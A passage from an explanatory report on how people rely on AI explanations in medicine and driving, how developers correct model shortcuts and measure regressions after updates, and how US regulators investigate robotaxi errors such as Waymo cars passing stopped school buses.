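This is 55% if the student uses the AI's true accuracy of about 73%, and 63% if the student treats the AI as 79.2% accurate. Some movement towards the wrong drug is therefore reasonable, and only the extra 8 percentage points are overreliance.

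In this study, explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the AI expressed uncertainty. They reduced performance by 3.1 points when the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 6.6 points when it gave its top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation removed the doubt that the percentages had raised. They propose showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident. They calculated the benefits of this policy but did not test it. The policy would fail on unfamiliar inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence.

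Less experienced students may not benefit from explanations. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

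### Does experience protect doctors?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. The doctors improved with AI whether or not it was right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with the prediction alone and that written explanations helped them least. Xu told MIT News that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

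This resilience is less impressive because the task was so hard that the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, whereas it lowered the public's accuracy by up to 21.1 points on an easier task. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did.

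Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with a written explanation. The 2025 version states that this order led to worse results when the AI was wrong. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026), the version in *Nature Medicine*, says only that the order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The order matters most for unusual patients, because doctors who defer to the AI on atypical cases give up their own better judgement. Zewe reports that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained unrelated features.

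Training doctors to use AI is not enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that this group scored significantly lower.

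*The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for written explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience diagnosed 20 patients each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with brief answers.

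Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Their data on how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis support a different reading. (Where there are two figures, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

| Advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
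|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with a brief answer. They did better with the explanation because they followed right advice more often and received more of it, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right about one more patient in 20. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. It was no longer significant when they looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, but this left out the cases where its help could have made the most difference. The list is the clearest cause for concern, because radiologists followed it most of the time even when its first choice was wrong. Seeing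 five named options may discourage doctors from considering others.

### A planner that decides through named concepts

The car study, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026), tested a different kind of explanation. The researchers modified a planner that Motional had trained on 80 hours of human driving. The planner is not an end-to-end model, because it works from a list of objects detected by a separate perception stage. It drafts 146 candidate paths, and a network combines each path with the scene into a list of numbers, z. A final layer turns z into a reward that measures how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car takes the path with the highest reward.

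The researchers removed that final layer and put two new ones in its place, which they call a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The first, C, converts z into scores for 8 to 10 concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, R′, calculates the reward from those scores alone:

reward = R′(C(z))

The team trained C on recordings with labelled concepts and R′ to prefer the paths the original planner had chosen, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A dashboard shows the concept scores of the chosen path as percentages.

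A simplified, invented example shows why the display is faithful. Suppose the planner compares a path that stops with one that continues, using only two scores, V for "approaching stopped vehicle" and S for "stopped", and the reward is (2V − 1) × S. If V is 0.8, the stopping path (S = 0.9) gets a reward of 0.54 and the continuing path (S = 0.1) gets 0.06, so the car stops. If V is 0.2, the stopping path gets −0.54 and the continuing path gets −0.06, so the car drives on. The scene can affect the choice only through these scores. By contrast, driving models that write a sentence before they plan can produce a path that hardly depends on the sentence.

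The guarantee applies to the scores, but it doesn't ensure that their names are accurate. On recordings kept out of training, C was right about the concepts 54% of the time on average. Only one in five of its detections of an approach to a stopped vehicle matched the label. It found 42% of the scenes with a nearby cyclist, but nearly all its cyclist detections were false. Yet R′ matched the original planner's ranking of paths with 94% to 95% accuracy. A few poorly recognised concepts could hardly produce such a close match, so the scores probably carry other information that their names don't describe.

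CW-Net hardly affected driving. In simulations on nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners, every loss of performance was under 1%, and the largest differences, slightly over 1%, favoured CW-Net. But the original planner was not very good. It avoided causing a collision in only 80% of the runs that began from a standstill, and adding concepts to a better planner might reduce performance more.

### The cone, the cyclist and the parked cars

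Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver, an engineer and a researcher. The 2024 version of their paper reports that every test took place on a closed course or private lot, but Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

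In one place the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. But the dashboard showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again, and the car stopped in the same place with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept scores. This counterfactual test ruled out the cone as the cause. The result is consistent with the planner responding as if there were a stopped vehicle, but it does not show what in the scene triggered that response.

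The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, which gave the driver good reason to think that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A rule-based backup system had stopped the car each time.

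The driver's caution was justified, but a low score was weak evidence by itself, because the concept classifier missed more than half of the cyclist scenes in the recordings. A planner could in principle respond to a cyclist through other concepts while this score stayed low. The later analysis of the planner's inputs and paths settled whether it was responding to the cyclist.

In the third case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the dashboard showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score for that concept fell and the car set off again. This test used a simpler version of the system, in which the original planner drives and the concept classifier only runs alongside it. The display could therefore have been wrong about why the car stopped, and the evidence that the parked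 vehicles were the cause comes from moving the car.

### What the online experiment measured

Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three cases to 120 people recruited online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other half saw a generic statement that the car had learned from human drivers. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. This difference is 1.58 times the typical spread of ratings within a group, a measure of effect size called Cohen's d. By convention, a value of 0.8 counts as large. For the individual cases, it was 1.04 for the cone, 1.39 for the cyclist and 0.83 for the parked cars. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the published article's online studies were larger than the track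 tests, used real situations from the streets of Las Vegas and had similar results.

The ratings show that people changed their minds, but not that they would have noticed an error or taken over in time. The researchers did not ask whether people agreed with the correct belief, because the explanation nearly stated it. They also dropped a fourth case after discovering that its explanation had not identified the real cause. The display had linked a sudden stop to "approaching stopped vehicle", but the fault was in the part of the planner that drafts the candidate paths, which CW-Net does not explain. In this case too, people who saw the explanation agreed significantly less with the driver's first belief, even though the explanation was wrong about the cause.

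Seven of the nine authors, including the chief executive, worked at Motional, which has an interest in showing that people can understand its cars. The team used a highly experimental planner, partly to produce more surprising events. Three cases chosen from such tests cannot show how often the display would help the driver of a more mature car.

### Why the two studies differ

Faithfulness, which the car researchers emphasise, accounts for little of the difference between the clinicians' and the driver's responses. The heatmaps correctly showed what the biased medical model relied on, yet clinicians still followed the model. The display in the parked-cars case was not guaranteed to be faithful, but it still led the driver to the right answer.

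The form of the explanation probably mattered more. A driver can check "Approaching stopped vehicle" by looking through the windscreen, whereas someone has to interpret a coloured patch over the ribs before there is a claim to check. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with faulty dog-breed models, only people who received both a warning and explanations with named concepts clearly rejected the models. But in the skin study, written explanations misled the public more than heatmaps did. They described the mole rather than the network's reasoning, and people without medical training could not judge whether the description supported the diagnosis.

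The safety driver also had more chances to learn. The car repeated its mistake in the same place, and the team could remove the cone and try again, with an engineer and a researcher on board. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw each patient once and could not rerun the model with the bones covered. Two thirds of them did not know such a bias was possible. More training might have helped, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that a general course on AI would not have been enough.

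The two groups also had different tasks. The driver wanted to know what the car would do next, which was the subject of the display, while the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. Even clinicians who realised that the model was using age still had to make the diagnosis themselves, so the heatmap could at best have returned them to their baseline of 73%. If the medical researchers had asked only whether clinicians still believed that the model was using the lungs, the heatmaps might have seemed useful too.

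A fairer comparison would give both groups the same test. Clinicians could predict a biased model's output for the next patient, and safety drivers could use a display that sometimes shows the wrong concept while researchers measure how quickly they take over. The dropped fourth case suggests drivers might overrely on such a display, much as the medical students did on GPT-4o.

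## How can a model be corrected once the fault is known?

A doctor or safety driver who notices an error can prevent harm that time, but the model will repeat the mistake until somebody corrects it. Developers can restrict where the model works, add a rule around it, adjust its internal activity, retrain its last layer or retrain all of it. This list runs from the smallest change to the largest, but a small change can reduce accuracy more than a large one.

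### Restricting the model or adding a rule

A hospital that knows surgical ink misleads its skin cancer model can stop using the model on marked skin. The restriction takes effect at once and leaves the model's other answers unchanged. But patients with marked skin lose whatever help the model gave, and staff have to remember the restriction.

Software can apply a restriction automatically. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, propose this for a model that predicts which weeks will bring dangerously high blood sugar to young people with type 1 diabetes. The software measures the average distance from a new week's data, x, to the k most similar weeks in the training data:

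d(x) = (‖x − x₁‖ + … + ‖x − xₖ‖) / k

A model can be set to give no prediction when an input's distance from the training data exceeds a threshold. This helps only if the fault affects unfamiliar inputs. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain may resemble many training images, so a model that relies on drains to detect collapse would still make a prediction and miss the collapse.

A rule changes how people or software use the output. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, give an example from emergency departments, where staff can use risk scores to decide whom to review first. Using 78,475 visits, they simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model predicting hospital admission. The model made its prediction three hours after arrival, when some patients had no results yet. They compared the updated model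 with one retrained on the old inputs, and looked at the 20% of patients with the highest scores.

| Model | Share of admitted patients without lab results on the list | Share of all admitted patients on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on old inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Lab results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Lab results added, with reserved places | 18.7% | 38.1% |

The update found more admitted patients overall, but only about 38 of the 889 who were untested, compared with 167 for the retrained model. Siddappa and colleagues trace most of this loss to an input that records whether a patient has lab results. The model had learned that untested patients are less ill, which is true on average but dangerous for a sick patient still waiting for a test. Without that input, the list still caught only 11.6% of admitted patients without results, so deleting it would not have been enough.

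The rule in the last row reserves the same share of places for untested patients as they had under the retrained model. It restored their chances with almost no loss, and did so again at a second hospital. But it did not make the model any better at identifying which untested patients were ill. The list with reserved places included 11.7% of the untested Black patients who were admitted, compared with 14.2% for the retrained model. The rule also works only for groups that the hospital has identified and records.

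### Locating a shortcut inside the model

If the fault is a shortcut, developers can try to remove it from the model's internal activity. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a procedure for this called Reveal2Revise:

1. Reveal the shortcut. Software groups images by what contributed to the model's output, and people inspect the unusual groups.
2. Model the bias. Developers find a direction in the internal activity that represents the shortcut.
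3. Revise the model so that its output depends less on that direction.
4. Re-evaluate the model on images with and without the shortcut, and repeat the steps if necessary.

In the first step, the team grouped skin images by their heatmaps, which revealed black circles left by microscopes. Rulers appear in different places and at different angles, so they did not form a group until the team sorted the images by how much each internal unit had contributed. This search can miss a very common shortcut, because it does not look unusual. When the team added noise to half of the heart recordings from one group of patients, those recordings formed an ordinary cluster. A specialist still has to examine the groups, because an unusual one may reflect a rare but genuine sign of disease.

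The second step uses a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activity along which images with a concept differ from images without it. Developers can calculate it by subtracting the average activity for images without the concept from the average for images with it, or by training a simple classifier to separate the two groups and using its weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues prefer the classifier for finding affected images and the vector based on averages for removing the shortcut, because the direction that best separates the two groups is not always the direction in which the concept changes the activity.

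The bias score of an image is its activity a projected onto the vector h:

s = h · a

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers. Skin images with a ruler average (5, 5) and images without one average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives h = (0.6, 0.8). The average image without a ruler scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the average image with one scores 7. A new image with activity (4, 7) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, so it probably contains a ruler.

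To remove the ruler's influence, developers subtract enough of h to bring the score down to the average for images without rulers:

a′ = a − (s − 2)h = (4, 7) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 2.2)

The new score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2. The rest of the network then uses a′ instead of a.

The score also helps people label data. They inspect the images with the highest scores, correct any wrong labels and recalculate the vector. In this way, the team found rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The score's accuracy depends on the choice of layer. In one network, its AUROC for separating X-rays with and without pacemakers was 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one. The best single unit in the later layer reached 0.91.

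### What the revisions cost

Pahde and colleagues compared four ways of doing the third step. Two retrain the network with an added penalty. RRR penalises the output's sensitivity to the pixels that show the artefact, so a person or a program must outline the artefact first. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to changes along the concept activation vector. The other two methods leave the weights unchanged and subtract the vector while the model runs, as in the example above. P-ClArC does this for every image, and reactive P-ClArC only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact.

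To measure the effects, the team planted one artefact in each of four datasets, in one diagnosis only. They added a black circle to 20% of melanomas, a timestamp to 10% of gut images showing disease, extra brightness to 10% of chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, and noise to 50% of heart recordings (electrocardiograms) from patients with a thickened heart wall. They then tested each model on clean cases and on copies where the artefact could appear with any diagnosis. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet50, a type of network, and its equivalent for heart recordings, first on clean cases and then on cases with the artefact.

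| Method | Skin | Gut | Chest | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 | 96 / 94 |
| RRR | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | not tested | 96 / 95 |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 | 96 / 96 |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 | 96 / 96 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 | 96 / 96 |

The heart accuracies are averages over 23 conditions, so a serious fault is not visible in them. With the noise present, the uncorrected model reported a thickened heart wall in 43% of patients who did not have one. RRR lowered this to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and both versions of P-ClArC to 2%.

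P-ClArC needs no retraining, but it reduced accuracy on clean images the most, by 14 points on gut images and 9 on chest images. With VGG16, an older type of network, it cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%. The reactive version of P-ClArC avoided nearly all of this loss. With ResNet50, RR-ClArC gave the best results on images and lowered accuracy by at most one point. With VGG16, however, it lowered accuracy on clean skin images by three points, and RRR worked better against the black circle.

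The methods improved vision transformers only slightly, except for RRR on skin images, which raised accuracy on images with the artefact from 27% to 59%. RR-ClArC raised it only from 27% to 31%, so most of the fault remained, even though the model's measured sensitivity to the artefact vector fell from 1.47 to 0.00. That fall is weak evidence of a repair because RR-ClArC trains the model to reduce this sensitivity.

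These tests also favoured the methods, because the team had planted the artefacts and knew which images contained them. Pahde and colleagues searched for real rulers, plasters and pacemakers too, but all the accuracies they report after revision are for planted artefacts.

### When a shortcut overlaps with a sign of disease

Subtracting a vector is harmless only if no useful information lies along it. In the two-number example, suppose a real sign of melanoma raises the first number. A melanoma without a ruler might have activity (7, 1) and a bias score of 5, well above the average of 2 for images without rulers. P-ClArC would subtract 3h and leave (5.2, −1.4), so the model would lose about a quarter of the evidence for cancer from an image with no ruler. The reactive version would make the same mistake if it corrected every image scoring above 4.5, halfway between the two averages.

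Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage and believe that this damage explains P-ClArC's poor results on clean chest X-rays. In their example, a skin model represents the colours of a dangerous lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing skin tone could make the model worse at recognising melanoma. The risk is similar for driving models, where Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed three features without establishing what those features represented.

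Removing a misleading feature from a model, even completely, does not teach it anything new. A network that relied on black circles to recognise melanoma may not have learned enough about the lesions themselves to classify them without the circles. Retraining it with a penalty for relying on the circles may help it learn to use other evidence.

### Retraining the last layer

A cheaper form of retraining keeps most of the network fixed. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, applied it to a model that reads ultrasound images of ovarian masses. They converted the model's internal activity into scores for 34 concepts, such as solid parts or fluid in the abdomen, and a final layer made the diagnosis from those scores. They then corrected errors as follows:

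1. For an image that the model gets wrong, software ranks the concepts by how strongly each affects the score of the right diagnosis.
2. It sets the top concept to 0 (absent) or 1 (present) and checks whether the diagnosis becomes correct. If neither value works, it tries every combination for the top two concepts, then the top three, and so on up to a limit.
3. It stores the altered concept scores with the right diagnosis as a new training example.
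4. The developers retrain only the final layer on these examples.

In an invented case, a model's final layer calculates 2 × solid parts + 1 × fluid + 3 × text label − 2, and a positive result means cancer. A harmless mass scores 0.2 for solid parts and 0.1 for fluid, but 0.8 for text label because someone typed a label on the image. The result is 0.9, so the model reports cancer. Setting the label score to 0 changes the result to −1.5, which corrects the diagnosis and shows the developers that the label caused the error.

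Thapa and colleagues write that retraining on such examples penalises reliance on irrelevant features. This may not be true, because in ordinary training an example changes each concept's weight in proportion to that concept's score. The label's score in the altered example is 0, so the example can't lower the weight of 3 that caused the error. Retraining can do more when the search has set a missing concept to 1, since it can then raise that concept's weight.

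The correction produced small gains. On 644 out-of-distribution ultrasound samples, accuracy rose from 0.740 to 0.753 and AUROC stayed at 0.839. On 164 familiar samples, accuracy stayed at 0.850. The original model, without the concept layer, had scored 0.890 on the familiar samples and 0.730 on the out-of-distribution set. Adding the layer therefore lowered accuracy on familiar samples by 0.040, more than the 0.013 that the correction gained on out-of-distribution samples.

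A gain of 1.3 points on 644 samples is about eight more correct answers. This is the number of errors the retraining fixed minus the number it introduced, but Thapa and colleagues report neither number. If the retraining fixed eight errors and introduced none, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If it fixed 20 and introduced 12, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The gain is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the retraining introduced no more than two errors.

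The correction caused no large overall loss of accuracy, but the model may not have become better at separating the diagnoses, because moving a decision threshold can raise accuracy without changing AUROC. It is also unclear whether the test was independent, because the team altered concepts on held-out data before retraining, and the only held-out ultrasound data they describe are the two test sets.

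Results were somewhat better on chest X-rays, where accuracy rose from 57% to 59% and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.84. But AUROC for oedema fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while it rose for three of the other four findings. Small claimed gains are a problem across the field. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated that in 86% of image classification papers, the claim to outperform earlier methods had more than a 5% chance of being false.

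### Retraining the whole model

Retraining every layer can replace a shortcut with better evidence, provided the same shortcut does not also work on the new training data. The simplest way to ensure this is rebalancing, in which developers show the network rare combinations of the shortcut feature and the diagnosis more often. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested rebalancing on chest X-rays chosen so that a patient's sex predicted fluid around the lung in 95% of training images. They also tried adding a penalty, distance correlation, to separate information about the disease from information about sex. Distance correlation is zero only when two sets of numbers are statistically independent.

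The table shows AUROC on ordinary test images and on images in which the link between sex and disease was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted a patient's sex from the part of the network meant for the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training | Ordinary images | Reversed link | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
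| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalanced with separation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Rebalancing repaired most of the visible fault but left some information about sex in the networks. This information may not affect the diagnosis, since the OSCAR experiments showed that networks can contain information they hardly use. But on retinal scans with a planted pattern, the combined method reached an AUROC of 0.98 with the link reversed, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the rebalanced networks' results varied widely between training runs. The choice of penalty also mattered. Without rebalancing, a penalty based on distance correlation scored only 0.49 on the reversed X-rays, while one based on mutual information, another measure of dependence, reached 0.85.

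Both approaches require the original training data and a label for the shortcut on each image, and neither corrects a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Developers who collect new data instead have to decide how much of the old data to use. In the diabetes study, Bilionis and colleagues found that retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, gave the best and most stable predictions. Retraining only on the latest patients gave less stable results and widened the differences between groups, such as those defined by sex or family income. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined AI medical devices approved in the United States and found that manufacturers had reported updates involving retraining on new data for under 2% of them.

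### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. An update fixes 50 of its errors but causes it to misread 30 scans it had previously read correctly. Average accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, so a report of the average alone would show the gain but not the 30 new errors.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these regressions negative flips and measures them as a share of all cases:

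negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Here the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. As a share of the cases the old version got right, it is 30/800, or 3.75%. Calculating either figure requires running both versions on the same cases, because two separate accuracy scores are not enough to work it out.

The same counts show how far to trust the gain. McNemar's test takes the cases that only one version got right and checks whether they split unevenly between the two versions. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. An update that fixed 200 cases and broke 180 would also gain two points, but it would change the diagnosis for many more patients, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

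Siddappa and colleagues measure regressions in a model that ranks patients. They take pairs in which the old model correctly ranked an admitted patient above one who went home, and calculate the percentage that the new model reverses. Among patients without lab results, ordinary retraining reversed 4.0% of these pairs and the update that added lab results reversed 5.7%. Some regressions therefore occur even when developers add no new kind of data.

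An updated model can be slightly better on average and still get many cases wrong that the old version got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) compared successive versions of language models and found more of these errors, called negative flips, where the overall improvement was smaller. Users who have learned when to trust the old version may then rely on the new one in cases it now gets wrong.

### Limiting regressions

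Most methods for limiting regressions keep the new model close to the old one. Positive-congruent training trains the new model to copy the old one on cases that the old one got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead mixes the two models' weights after training. If a weight is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, an equal mixture uses 0.4. On text classification, this reduced negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) by up to a factor of three while keeping the gain in accuracy. NeuRecover, described in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), changes only a small number of weights, chosen to avoid disturbing cases that already work. According to the report, earlier studies had reduced regressions but had not shown a repair that caused none.

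An updated model that stays close to the old one also keeps some of its errors. When Siddappa and colleagues trained their update to keep the old model's correct rankings, it fixed fewer of the incorrect ones. Adding a new diagnosis creates a similar conflict. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that a network may learn new categories poorly if training strongly protects the old ones.

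A method can also prevent the regressions being measured without preventing the harm. In another version of the emergency department model, Siddappa and colleagues froze the old model and added a separate term for lab results. Untested patients stayed in the same order relative to one another, so no pairs among them were reversed. But the list caught only 7.3% of the untested patients who needed admission, because tested patients had moved above them. Reserving places on the list worked better than any change to the model that the team tried.

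### Why the original failures cannot prove the repair

A model can learn the right answers to the cases that exposed a fault and become worse on others. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) shows this with small networks that sort short sequences of symbols, a task with so few possible inputs (19,530) that the researchers could test them all. In one attempted repair, they retrained networks with many extra sequences in which one symbol kept recurring. Every retrained network then handled the five sequences that consist of one symbol repeated six times, but the total number of failures rose, probably because the repeated difficult examples had displaced more varied ones. A later mixture of training data produced one network with no failures, but another network trained on it still had 68. Enriching the training data did work on a different task, counting symbols. One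 network had failed on 42 of 335,922 possible inputs, and all five networks trained on the enriched data got every input right. Nobody can test every possible X-ray or street scene, so a hospital or car company could easily mistake a harmful repair for a successful one.

Tests on new cases can also mislead developers who look only at average accuracy. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports attempts to repair image classifiers by changing their weights directly. The classifiers recognised 12 breeds, but further training on mislabelled photographs had led them to label six breeds with the names of two similar ones. On unseen photographs of those six breeds, the repaired versions of the most heavily damaged networks were still 29.9 percentage points less accurate than an undamaged network. On the two similar breeds, they were 8.0 points more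 accurate, presumably because they still overused those names.

Choosing the repair with the best score can also mislead developers, because scores vary by chance. If a developer tries 20 repairs that have no real effect, and chance moves each measured score by about one point, the best will appear to gain nearly two points. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often this happens, mostly with models that work on tables of data. When developers accepted any update that improved the score on the data used to choose it, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. The share was 38% to 64% for apparent gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for those above two points.

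Sunaryono's remedy divides the labelled cases into three parts, chooses an update on two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed minimum. In the main test, this reduced the share of false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%. However, it also rejects real improvements that are small or rest on few cases.

Repairs for rare failures are often tested on only a few cases. If a hospital finds 20 new patients of the kind its model used to misdiagnose, and the repaired model diagnoses all 20 correctly, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

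## What happens after a self-driving car makes an error?

A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet within days of finding a fault, but it does not make the final judgment on whether the repair worked. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand the company's evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been through this process several times since 2025. The best documented case began when its cars drove past stopped school buses, and NHTSA is now reviewing whether the repair was adequate.

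### From an error to a recall

The process normally has five steps:

1. The company reports crashes. An NHTSA order from 2021, the Standing General Order, requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes.
2. NHTSA opens a defect investigation, which starts with a preliminary evaluation. It can demand documents and data, and can seek penalties if the company does not answer fully.
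3. If the company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report within five working days. The report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the sequence of events and the remedy.
4. The company applies the remedy, which for software is usually an update sent over the network. It then owes NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.
5. If NHTSA doubts the remedy, it opens a recall query, which can lead to a new or wider recall.

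Companies call these recalls voluntary because they decide to recall vehicles before NHTSA orders them to. But once a company has found a safety defect, the law requires it to file a report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can also investigate these events. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes but cannot order a recall.

The first step works poorly for errors that don't end in a crash. In January 2026, a crash report led NHTSA to open the investigation described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school bus investigation, however, started from a news story. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless car came out of a side street and stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front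 of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road.

NHTSA knew of only that one incident when it opened the investigation on 17 October. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others. School districts' own cameras caught many of them. Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Without such cameras, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on Waymo to report its own violations.

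### What an investigator needs from the car

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, the agency asked for:

- the exact version of the software and hardware in the car
- all video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it
- the same video synchronised with the path the car planned, the paths it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed
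- the time of any request for remote help, and video of what the remote assistant did.

Video from a bus shows that the car drove on. The planned and predicted paths help to show whether the car failed to recognise the bus or recognised it but expected it to move, and these errors need different repairs. The software version shows whether the error began with a particular release. NHTSA therefore also asked for every relevant change to the system since March 2020, with the date and reason for each.

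It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Citations alone don't give the failure rate, since twelve violations would be 1.2% of 1,000 encounters but 0.012% of 100,000.

One request came close to asking for what researchers call an explanation. Waymo had to explain briefly why the software made each decision. Where the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that influenced the decision. Failing to answer could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. Predicted paths are easy to supply if the software calculates them as a separate step, but a company with an end-to-end model might have none to show.

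In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, though video alone might have suggested that it had not. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also waited one second before responding to an emergency, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

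Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software, which would have started braking about four seconds before the impact. The replay was a useful test of the repair, but it covered only this crash.

The other crash happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responds after a collision. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Regulators depend heavily on companies for this evidence, so an incomplete report can hide the most important part of an error.

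### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

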